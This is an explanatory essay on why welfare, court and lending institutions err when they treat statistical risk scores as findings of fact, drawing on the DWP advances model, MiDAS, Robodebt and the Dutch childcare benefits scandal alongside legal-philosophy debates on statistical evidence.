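# How AI systems should communicate risk scores so that institutions do not treat them as verdicts

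## What a risk score is and how an agency uses it

A risk score is a number or rank that a statistical model assigns to a person or case to estimate how likely some outcome is. Welfare agencies use these scores to look for fraud and wrong payments, child protection services to sort reports about families, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay. A useful score can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Some institutions have acted on scores as though the model had established a fact about the person, while others have largely ignored them.

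In Britain, someone who has just claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, puts these requests through a fraud model. If the model marks a request as high risk, it goes to a DWP employee, who must decide whether to pay.

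### From past records to the case file

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes most of this process. DWP first trained the model on the details and outcomes of past requests, so that it would learn which details tend to go with fraud. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the training data also included fraud referrals. "Fraud" in this data therefore means what officials earlier decided or suspected was fraud, and undetected fraud is counted among the honest cases.

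Few people outside the department can inspect the data or the model. DWP withholds the details under a freedom-of-information exemption, arguing that fraudsters could use them. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) examined 51 information requests about the department's fraud tools and found that it had answered seven successfully. The watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain accepts DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026), but the evidence for this remains classified.

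When a new request comes in, the model uses the claim data to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. This score is a predicted probability, which is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, of a named outcome within a named time. Some models only rank cases, without indicating how likely the outcome is in any of them. A model that gives probabilities is calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 30 per cent of the cases it scores at 30 per cent, and likewise for other scores. Calibration describes groups of cases, and it has formal limits that matter when an official is looking at one person.

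The agency then applies a cut-off, the score above which it handles a case differently. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, says that the Advances model gives each claimant a score and that DWP staff review those above the cut-off. The cut-off turns the score into a yes-or-no flag, so a request just above it gets the same flag as one far above it. DWP's record does not give the cut-off's value.

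An agency could have the system recommend an action, such as "ask for proof of rent", instead of giving a likelihood. It could also have the system abstain, or give no output, on a case where its prediction is too uncertain.

DWP's employee gets neither of these. The employee receives the request with no score, no risk rating and no indication that a model sent it, and then reviews all the available information. The department also mixes in some requests that the model rated low risk. DWP describes the arrangement as a protection against human bias. How well it works must depend partly on the mix, because if nearly every referral came from the high-risk group, staff could soon learn that a referral usually meant high risk.

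Even a hidden score has an effect, because it can change the default from paying a claimant to making them wait. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, reports that requests that no fraud control had flagged were usually paid the same day, while high-risk requests that an employee later approved had a median delay of one day.

The claimant sees the decision and can appeal it in the usual way, but there is no separate procedure for challenging the model. DWP records the outcome and may later use it as training data, since it retrains the model from time to time. The outcome also measures the model's success, because the fairness assessment counts a referral as "correct" when an employee refused payment. If employees tended to refuse whatever was referred to them, the model would look more accurate, which is a good reason not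 to show them the score.

### Looking, acting and concluding

An agency can use the same score to choose whom to look at, to decide what to do to someone, or to conclude that something is true. These uses need very different degrees of certainty.

DWP presents its models as tools for choosing which claims to review. In October 2025, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported that the department had one machine learning model in use and four more in development and testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November 2026 that DWP was testing a model to select claims for review, with staff making every decision. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that the government told an MP a month earlier that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for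 fraud investigation". The word "directly" means the answer does not rule out an investigation that starts after an employee has looked at the claim. Still, when a score only selects cases for a quick check, a mistake wastes some staff time and causes a short delay.

Claimants have more to lose when the score determines what an official does next. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, describes councils that use the risk score to decide how much evidence a benefit claimant must produce. Officials may accept copies of documents from a low scorer, while a high scorer may have to supply originals and may get follow-up calls and home visits. *Risky business*, an older article by Stevens for welfare advisers, describes claimants who went without benefit for months after DWP had flagged them as a high fraud risk. They lost this money without any official having to conclude that they had done anything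 wrong. Currie and Spring learned from a 2023 disclosure that the team involved worked from data matching and did not use the Advances model.

A finding is an institution's formal conclusion that something is true of a person, such as that a claimant committed fraud, reached on evidence and under a stated standard. A case can be labelled fraud without such a finding. DWP staff review a random sample of claims for the national statistics, and DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that they can class a case as fraud on a suspicion of intent. The department's investigators, however, have to gather evidence that would prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. An agency may also have to withdraw a finding. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reported that the department had rescinded almost 200 fines from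 2023 to 2025, citing procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". The fines depended on what officials could later show, regardless of what first drew attention to those claimants.

DWP itself switches between these uses when it describes the Advances model. In one reply that Currie and Spring collected, the department wrote that the model marks requests as having the potential for "a high risk of incorrectness". The public record describes the output as a probability of fraud. The fairness assessment describes the requests that employees refused as "confirmed to be fraudulent by a human decision maker". A refusal has limited consequences, because the claimant can ask again and the main claim goes ahead separately. But a reader who saw only the last description would mistake a refusal for a finding of fraud.

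### One hundred thousand claimants

A made-up example with round numbers shows how reliable a flag is. An agency pays 100,000 claimants, and 2 per cent of them, or 2,000 people, receive the wrong amount. This 2 per cent is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. The agency's model flags 70 per cent of those 2,000 claimants, or 1,400 people. It also flags 5 per cent of the 98,000 claimants who receive the right amount, or 4,900 people.

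| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Right amount | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All | 6,300 | 93,700 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,300 people with a flag, 1,400 receive the wrong amount, or 22 per cent. As a formula:

(0.70 × 0.02) ÷ (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.014 ÷ 0.063 ≈ 0.22

A model can catch 70 per cent of errors and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, which surprises people who expect it to be right about 70 per cent of them. The 70 per cent is a share of the 2,000 wrong payments, not of the 6,300 flags, most of which come from the much larger group whose payments are right. The proportion of flags that are right also depends heavily on the base rate. If 10 per cent of claimants received the wrong amount and the model performed as before, 61 per cent of its flags would be right. At a base rate of half a per cent, fewer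 than 7 per cent would be.

This model is good for choosing whose claims to check. Staff would expect to find 1,400 wrong payments among the 6,300 claimants it flags, but only 126 among 6,300 claimants picked at random. A flag is poor grounds for stopping someone's money, since 4,900 of the 6,300 flagged claimants have the right payment. It cannot support a finding of fraud at all, because a wrong payment may be the claimant's honest mistake or an official's error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) divides DWP's overpayments for 2025-26 into an estimated £6.8 billion of fraud, £2.0 billion of claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion of officials' mistakes. The fraud figure is itself based on suspected intent.

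The invented figure of 22 per cent is close to one from real reviews. Under a programme called Targeted Case Review, DWP staff check Universal Credit claims that the department considers at risk of being incorrect. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. Staff found something incorrect, including underpayments, in 243,600 of them (21 per cent), and nothing wrong in about four in five. The Advances model does not select these claims, so these figures do not measure its accuracy.

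For the Advances model, DWP reports that fraud was found 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random sample, compared with a ratio of 11 in the invented example. With a base rate of 2 per cent, a ratio of 2.9 would mean about 6 wrong payments in every 100 flags. The true base rate for advances is unknown. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official concedes that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests (Schofield, 2025). According to the letter, staff refused about 7,000 requests over three years that the model had rated high risk.

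### Four ways to word the same output

The agency in the example must now choose what an official's screen shows about one of the 6,300 people. Several options would be accurate.

An official who sees only the word "flagged" knows that the case passed a threshold, but not what the threshold is, how far the case exceeded it, or how often flags turn out to be right. "High risk" sounds more informative, and it is true in the sense that flagged people are eleven times as likely as the average claimant to receive the wrong amount. But an official who has only that label cannot know that 78 out of 100 people in the flagged group receive the right payment.

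"Top 7 per cent" is a rank, rounded up from 6.3. It would be just as true at an agency that had never made a wrong payment, because somebody always scores highest. Of the four, only "22 in 100" lets the official work out that the payment is probably right. But it is an average over everyone with a flag. The claimant who barely crossed the cut-off may have a chance well below 22 per cent, and the highest scorer a chance far above it. The average can also hide differences between groups. In DWP's data for 2024-25, employees refused high-risk requests from people aged 55 to 65 only 0.58 times as often as those from people aged 35 to 44, so the same flag was a weaker sign of trouble in the older group.

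A vendor might prefer a fifth wording, that the model classifies 94.5 per cent of claimants correctly. This is also true, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 98 per cent of them correctly.

All of these describe the same person and the same calculation, and a perfectly careful official who knew the whole table would act the same way whichever one they saw. Real officials seldom have the table, and they may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without properly weighing other evidence. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), which covers anti-fraud work in American federal agencies, treats over-reliance on a risk score as a predictable result of how people decide under pressure, which agencies should therefore design around. DWP's decision to hide the rating from its staff rests on a similar expectation.

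The way a risk score is presented may not change how an agency uses it. Officials might disregard the score however it is presented. Presentation might also make little difference where the agency's procedures already attach a consequence to a flag, such as holding a payment until someone has looked at it. When an institution treats a score as a finding, the score becomes a verdict even though nobody weighed any evidence to reach it. The cause may be the wording on the screen or the setting in which the score is used. The question is therefore whether presentation changes what institutions do, and whether better design or different model training can improve it.

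## Why a high probability is not a finding

A 22 per cent chance that a payment is wrong is plainly too low to support a finding. It is tempting to think that a better model would solve this, and that if 99 flags in 100 were right, the flag itself would show what the person had done. Courts have mostly refused to reason this way from bare statistics. Many legal philosophers think the courts are right, although Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, defends what he calls the heretical view that statistics alone should sometimes be enough. Applied to risk scores, the argument against relying on them runs:

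1. A score reports how often an outcome occurs among people with similar records.
2. A finding asserts that something is true of this person.
3. A finding needs evidence that depends on what this person did.
4. A score alone therefore cannot support a finding, however high it is.

Almost all the disagreement is about the third line.

### From the group to the person

Courts use risk tools to estimate a defendant's probability of recidivism from their history and other attributes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes recidivism as future arrest. Even if a tool is calibrated, so that police later arrest 60 of every 100 defendants who score 60 per cent, the score does not identify which 60.

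Some legal scholars call the step from a probability based on group data to a conclusion about one person "group to individual" inference. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) connects it with the problem of choosing a reference class, the group the person is compared with. Suppose a claimant is self-employed and applying for the first time. Wrong payments may be common among the self-employed and rare among first-time applicants, so a model with different inputs could give her a different score. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that nobody should presume that a rule learned from data fits any given person, especially where the risk of harm is high, and that the burden of proof should shift towards the decision-maker.

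A finding also allows other people to act on it, which an estimate does not. Thomson (1986) points out in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that when jurors say "the defendant is guilty" at the end of a trial, other people impose a penalty. Nothing follows if a spectator says the same words. An agency's finding of fraud likewise allows other officials to recover money or add a fine without reopening the question.

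Civil courts do not need certainty to make a finding. The Scottish judge Lord Prosser remarked in 1998 that "probable" does not mean "proved" in ordinary language, but that civil courts treat what they hold to be probable as proved. If a probability can be enough, there must be some reason other than uncertainty why a high risk score is not a finding.

### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

In 1941 a bus forced a driver in Massachusetts to swerve into a parked car, and did not stop. The driver sued Rapid Transit, the only company that ran a line on that street. Civil courts apply the balance of probabilities, which textbooks explain as a probability above 50 per cent, and the bus was probably Rapid Transit's. The driver still lost. Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that the state's highest court thought the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured the driver's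 claim, but held that this was "not enough".

Philosophers have since turned the case into the Blue Bus example. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two scenarios. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. The probability is the same in both, yet a court would normally accept the testimony and reject the market share.

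The probability can be much higher in the gatecrasher example, which goes back to the philosopher L. J. Cohen in 1977. Enoch and colleagues imagine 1,000 people at a stadium, only ten of whom bought tickets. John was there, so it is 99 per cent likely that he got in without paying. Convicting him on this evidence would mean convicting everyone in the stadium, including the ten who paid.

The legal scholar Charles Nesson posed a similar puzzle about prisoners. In Ross's version, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard, following a plan the other prisoner knew nothing about. If a prosecutor charges one of the 100 and has no other evidence, the man charged is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people would still refuse to convict him. The evidence against him would be the same if he were the one who took no part.

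### What the statistics lack

Thomson thinks the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi causes an accident on a night when Red Cab operates six out of ten taxis in town. If a witness says the taxi looked red to him, its being red would explain why. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also provide a causal connection, because it would help explain the crash. The company's share of the taxis neither explains the accident nor results from it.

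Thomson still accepts that statistical evidence, such as a gap between the racial make-up of a firm's workforce and that of the local population, can support a claim of discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the gap and the firm's refusal to hire the plaintiff.

Thomson grants that a causal connection need not make guilt any more probable. But without one, she argues, a jury that convicts the right person is merely lucky. She imagines two men who independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills him. The first man is 95 per cent likely to be the killer, and he certainly tried to kill the victim. Thomson still sympathises with those who think it unjust to convict him of murder on that probability alone.

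Enoch and colleagues focus instead on what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket does not know that it has lost until the result comes out. They know once they read the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the risk of a misprint is also one in a million, because the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers had the ticket won. Similarly, the witness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus if the bus had belonged to another company, but Blue Bus's market share would have been the same.

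David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher do not think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose for their children between a legal system that convicts only when it knows the accused is guilty and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first "knowledge fetishism". Their legal objection to statistical evidence is about incentives and comes from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If 98 per cent of the crowd at a stadium are gatecrashers and courts convict on that basis, John, a spectator, faces conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a risk score based on age, household and rent would give a benefit claimant no reason to report honestly, since doing so would not lower the score.

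Smith objects that sensitivity does not correctly separate the evidence a court may rely on from the evidence it may not. Suppose looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop and one customer pays for another. Joe was carrying one of the 100. If he stole it on impulse and would otherwise have left with nothing, the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt, but a court should still not convict him on it. Conversely, a court may properly rely on a witness who, unknown to anyone, would have given the same testimony even if it were false. A witness who does lie is also a problem for Thomson, because a false report has no causal link to the event it describes, yet a court with no reason to doubt the witness would be right to accept it.

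Under Smith's own test, normic support, evidence supports a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion's being false would need more explanation than its being true. The witness's testimony passes because, if she is wrong, she must have lied or hallucinated, or another company's bus must have carried the Blue Bus logo. The evidence against Joe fails because nothing would need explaining if he turned out to be the customer who paid. Smith would add this test to the existing probability thresholds, so a finding would require both a high enough probability and normic support.

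Smith's test is easy to apply to a score. If someone with a 95 per cent fraud score proves to be honest, nobody has to explain why, because about five in every 100 people with that score were expected to be honest. But if a claimant is honest when she denies having a job, somebody has to explain a payslip from that job in her name. However, Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, offers a counterexample to the test and argues that the test does not explain the reluctance to rely on statistics.

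Sarah Moss, another philosopher, holds that proof beyond reasonable doubt requires knowledge. According to a review in Jotwell, she thinks that knowing something requires ruling out the "relevant" possibilities in which it is false. The stadium figures make it unlikely that John bought a ticket, but they do not rule out that he did. *The Reasonable and the Relevant* also uses relevant alternatives to model standards of proof, on the ground that evidence can deal with a possible error as well as change a probability. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects Moss's account because it depends on a moral rule, roughly that one should keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics.

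The principle in the third line of the argument is well supported, but the reason it holds is disputed, because none of these theories is generally accepted. The incentive argument is probably the most useful for an institution, because it does not depend on settling what knowledge is.

### Profiles and particular acts

A risk score is more like a criminal profile than a crowd in a stadium, because a past conviction may have a real link to later crime, while sitting in the stadium has only an accidental link to cheating. In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) ask whether such a real link makes a profile evidence of guilt. They distinguish the generic hypothesis that a person commits burglary at some time from the specific hypothesis that he committed this one.

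Suppose people with past convictions commit 80 per cent of an area's burglaries but make up 1 per cent of its population. A past conviction is then about 80 times as common among burglars as among other people. The usual calculation is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If other evidence had put a suspect's guilt at even odds, a past conviction would raise the odds to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent.

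Di Bello and colleagues reject this use of the figure because it is an average over many kinds of burglary. In a second example, past offenders commit 40 per cent of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas and 70 per cent of night-time ones. In poor areas, the figures are 90 per cent by day and 95 per cent by night. If all four kinds are equally common, the average is 74 per cent, but the right figure for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area is 40 per cent. Courts seldom have such a breakdown, so they cannot know how much weight the profile deserves. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the profile is not evidence of the specific crime at all.

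That goes further than their example supports. Forty per cent is still 40 times the population share of 1 per cent, and would raise a 50 per cent probability of guilt to about 98 per cent. Their better-supported point is that a general figure may be wrong for the case at hand, by an amount that nobody in the courtroom can work out.

Many scores mix a profile with facts about the case. A fraud model might use a claimant's age along with her bank account's link to an earlier false claim. That link does depend on what somebody did, but an official who sees only "87 per cent" cannot tell whether the link or her age produced the number. A finding would have to rest on the link itself, which the claimant can explain or dispute.

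### Fallible witnesses, DNA and the cost of refusing statistics

About 30 of every 100 buses that the Blue Bus witness identifies belong to other companies. Some scholars infer that all evidence is ultimately statistical, which would make a risk score no different in kind from other evidence. Thomson is willing to grant the premise. A court may use statistics to decide how far to trust a witness's eyesight, but it is then asking whether the bus caused what the witness reports, a question that does not arise for market share. Di Bello and colleagues compare a witness who saw a young man flee a burglary with figures showing that young men commit more burglaries. Both identify the defendant only as a young man, but the witness saw him at the time and place of the crime.

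People who model legal proof with probability theory can accept the distinction between a high probability and a finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces criticism of their approach to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe in 1971. One standard complaint concerns claims with two parts, such as fraud, which requires a false claim and dishonesty. If each part is 70 per cent probable and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) answers that the law asks each part to meet the standard separately, and that the choice of standard is a policy matter outside probability theory. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the use of probability in two English family-court cases against criticism from the Court of Appeal, but do not claim that a probabilistic approach is necessary or sufficient for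 good fact-finding.

DNA is a harder case. Police sometimes run a sample from a crime scene through a database and get a "cold hit", a match with someone who has no other known link to the crime. Smith cites American convictions based on little more than such a match. Even when a coincidental match is very unlikely, the defendant's guilt can be unlikely too, as Thomson shows with an imaginary killer who is one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall. If one man in ten million has all four features, there are 100 such men in a billion, and a defendant who has them is only 1 per cent likely to be the killer on that evidence alone.

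Smith concedes that his test would block convictions based only on a cold hit, a match found by searching a DNA database, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that almost no other trial evidence would pass the test either. Enoch and colleagues require evidence to depend on what the person did. DNA meets this requirement, despite the statistics that come with it, because police would probably not have found the culprit's DNA at the scene if he had not committed the crime. A score that a model calculated before the crime from someone's age and record does not meet it, because the score would be the same whether or not that person committed the crime.

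Refusing to rely on good statistics can also lead to more mistakes. If Blue Bus ran 80 per cent of the buses, a finding against it would have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and a finding in its favour an 80 per cent chance. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, argues that concern about injustice would therefore seem to favour the injured person. Ross points to litigation over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence, in which any of several companies might have caused the harm and no evidence shows which one did. Denying the victim compensation in such cases can also be a serious injustice.

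These arguments are strong when a court must decide and no better evidence exists. A welfare agency is seldom in that position, because it can ask for a bank statement or call an employer. Realistic scores are also less accurate than the argument assumes. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, most of the flags were wrong. If a score became far more reliable than investigators, the case for relying on it would be much stronger. Enoch and colleagues admit that incentives will sometimes be too weak a reason to give up the extra accuracy.

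Administrative bodies can often act on weaker evidence than criminal courts require, but the problem with relying on a high probability alone still applies to them. Rapid Transit won a civil case, in which anything above 50 per cent was supposed to be enough for the plaintiff to win. A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, but the Massachusetts court objected to the kind of evidence. On Thomson's account, civil and criminal juries must both be sure that the evidence has the right connection to the event, though a civil jury may be much less sure of it.

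The objection does hold for decisions that are not findings, such as choosing which claims to check. Enoch and colleagues note that a deli's poor record is reason enough to avoid its sandwiches.

### Predictions and present facts

When a fraud score is calculated, the claimant either has or has not misstated her income, and bank records, payslips and her own account may show which. An institution that treats the score as a verdict does not obtain that evidence, and instead infers that she lied from how often people with similar records did.

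Scores for reoffending, a child's removal from home or loan default concern events that have not happened, so there is no trace for an investigator to find. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that profiles are better suited to such predictions than to questions about past events. A judge deciding on pretrial release, for example, wants to know whether the defendant will commit any offence, and does not have to connect him to a particular one.

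A forecast can still draw on facts about the individual. Thomson describes a lottery in which the seller tears up Bertha's ticket stub before the draw. Anyone who knows this has a much better reason than the odds to expect Bertha to lose. A threat against a named person, or a borrower's redundancy notice, might provide a similar reason in a real forecast. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Di Bello and colleagues observe that people are less uneasy about diagnostic evidence, such as traces of a crime, than about predictive evidence. They doubt that this is the important difference, since motive is predictive and courts accept it when it belongs to the facts of the case.

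Treating a predictive score as a verdict means taking a likelihood as a settled fact about what someone is or will do. A judge who reads a 60 per cent risk of reoffending as "reoffender" ignores the 40 per cent chance that the person will not reoffend. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* discusses the American case of Eric Loomis, in which a court consulted a risk assessment whose method was a trade secret and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis argued that this infringed his right to an individualised sentence, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Detention makes a mistaken forecast hard to detect, because nobody learns what the person would have done if free.

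A child's removal is an unusual outcome to predict because it is an official decision. If social workers remove a child because of a high score, the prediction comes true whether or not the child was in danger. Whether someone has already harmed the child is a separate question, and answering it requires evidence about that child and home.

A lender that declines an application because of a 30 per cent chance of default has not made a finding and does not need one. It would be treating the score as a verdict if it recorded the applicant as someone who does not pay debts. Fraud scores can lead to a similar mistake, because "high risk of fraud" could describe a claim that is already false or a claimant who might lie next year. An investigator today can establish only whether the claim is false.

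## How welfare agencies came to treat matches and flags as fraud

Between 2013 and 2021, agencies in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands demanded money from people, or investigated them, because two sets of records disagreed or a model had given them a high risk score. Inquiries, auditors and courts have since examined these schemes. In many cases, agencies accused people of fraud without any official weighing the evidence and concluding that they were guilty.

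### How the doubt disappears

The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described part of the process in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Recipients cannot check the conclusion, so they must trust it or start again. Every large organisation relies on this practice, because nobody has time to read everything behind every decision. It also gives influence to whoever draws the conclusion.

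The following case is invented, but it combines steps that the Dutch benefits service really used. A model gives a woman's application for childcare benefit a score of 0.83 because it resembles past applications that contained errors. The score is above the cut-off, so the application joins a list for manual review. The reviewer can see that the model selected it, but not why. He asks her to prove that she is entitled to the money. She sends most of the documents, but he records the whole claim as incorrect. She now has a large debt, which the service's rules treat as a sign of intent or gross negligence. Her file therefore describes her as dishonest or reckless, although the score only concerned a possible mistake on a form.

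Welfare agencies came to treat a likely error as an actual error, and then to treat the error as fraud. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry found the second mistake at Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits service. It concluded that the service's model was meant to find applications with a higher chance of error, but that in practice officials confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the service's study of how it treated the people its model selected, quotes this conclusion.

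An agency that wants money back would normally have to show that it paid too much. The request for documents instead requires the claimant to show that the payment was right, so a lost letter or a missing payslip counts against her.

The earlier example of 100,000 claimants shows how large this effect might be. The model flagged 6,300 people, of whom 4,900 were receiving the right amount. Suppose the agency writes to all 6,300 and stops the payments of anyone who does not reply in full, and that one in five of the 4,900 fails to do so. The agency then stops 980 correct payments. Even if it also stops all 1,400 wrong ones, 41 per cent of the payments it stops are correct. The agency would record 38 per cent of the flags as right (2,380 of 6,300), when the true figure is 22 per cent. If it trained its next model on those records, the model would partly learn to identify people who do not reply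 fully to letters.

Accepting a flag is also less work than questioning it. A reviewer who doubts a flag has to find out what happened and justify letting the claim through, while one who accepts it may only have to wait for a deadline to pass. Agencies can also have a financial reason to accept flags. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authorities had to show that their new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, which it calls a "perverse incentive". Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession in which the state's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

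The systems that these agencies built produced quite different things:

| System | Period | Output | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013–2015 | A fraud determination | Penalties and collection, often with no human check |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | An amount of debt | A demand for repayment |
| Dutch childcare and rent benefit model | 2013–2019 | A score from 0 to 1 | An official reviewed the highest scorers |
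| Rotterdam welfare model | 2017–2021 | A score from 0 to 1, and a rank | The city investigated people near the top |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began deciding fraud cases with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It looked for discrepancies, such as between a claimant's reported earnings and an employer's records. According to claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, the system then sent them a questionnaire with ten days to answer, and if they missed the deadline it determined that they had misled the agency on purpose.

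In these cases the agency inferred intent from people's failure to reply. Some of these failures were easy to explain, because MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, some from 2007. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given the accused proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

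The system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93 per cent, Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported. That rate covers only findings that no human had reviewed, not all 50,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. At that point the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of the 50,000 findings were false, and it was still checking others.

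Open Minds gives a similar figure of 92 per cent, because only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The appeal figure alone would be weak evidence about the system, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but the state's review of its own findings does not depend on who appealed.

In February 2017, Bridge Michigan described the case of Jason Doss, a 37-year-old from suburban Detroit. The agency had taken more than $14,000 from his pay and said he still owed nearly $70,000, almost all of it penalties and interest. He was one of many workers who said the agency had never told them exactly what they had done wrong. According to another Bridge Michigan report, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions and had made matters worse by automatically adding large penalties.

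Compensation did not come until 2024, and only a minority of the people accused received it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* could seek damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The settlement covers only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. A report in the AI Incident Database puts their number at about 8,100, out of roughly 40,000 whom the system had accused. The average payment is less than $2,500 before lawyers' fees.

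### Australia's Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns, as The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* explains. It used no risk score or prediction. Because a tax return does not show when in the year someone earned the money, the scheme averaged annual income, treating it as if it had arrived in equal amounts every fortnight.

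Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplified rate), the government will ask her for A$6,500 that she does not owe.

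Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, and people who claim benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to have one. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, called averaging "patently unreliable" when used "without other evidence", in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, according to theregisterau's *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement*. Their old payslips were the evidence the agency needed before claiming they owed anything.

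An error rate makes little sense for Robodebt, unlike for MiDAS, because averaging could not show who owed money or how much, though some of the people billed may have owed something. The commission found that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", in a passage that Australia's prime minister quoted on the day the report was released (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The Independent reported that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that officials had pressed ahead despite knowing it was unlawful.

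The government settled a first class action in November 2020 by agreeing to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts, with A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in September 2025, after the commission's findings prompted new claims. RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

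With the Dutch model, unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, an official made every decision. According to an investigation by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, the model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality and how far the family lived from the childcare centre. In principle, staff checked every application with a score above 0.8, and then the next highest. The authority found that the official handling a case could not see which indicators had raised its score.

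According to Amnesty International, parents who tried to find out what was wrong with their application often got no answer. An official could have told them which document was missing, even without being able to explain why the model had selected them.

Until October 2019, the service applied the law strictly, according to Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible for benefits. If some information was missing, or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution, staff could treat the entire claim as unjustified and reclaim all of it. The service regularly added new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the model's training data, so a claim that failed over a small gap could become an example of an incorrect application.

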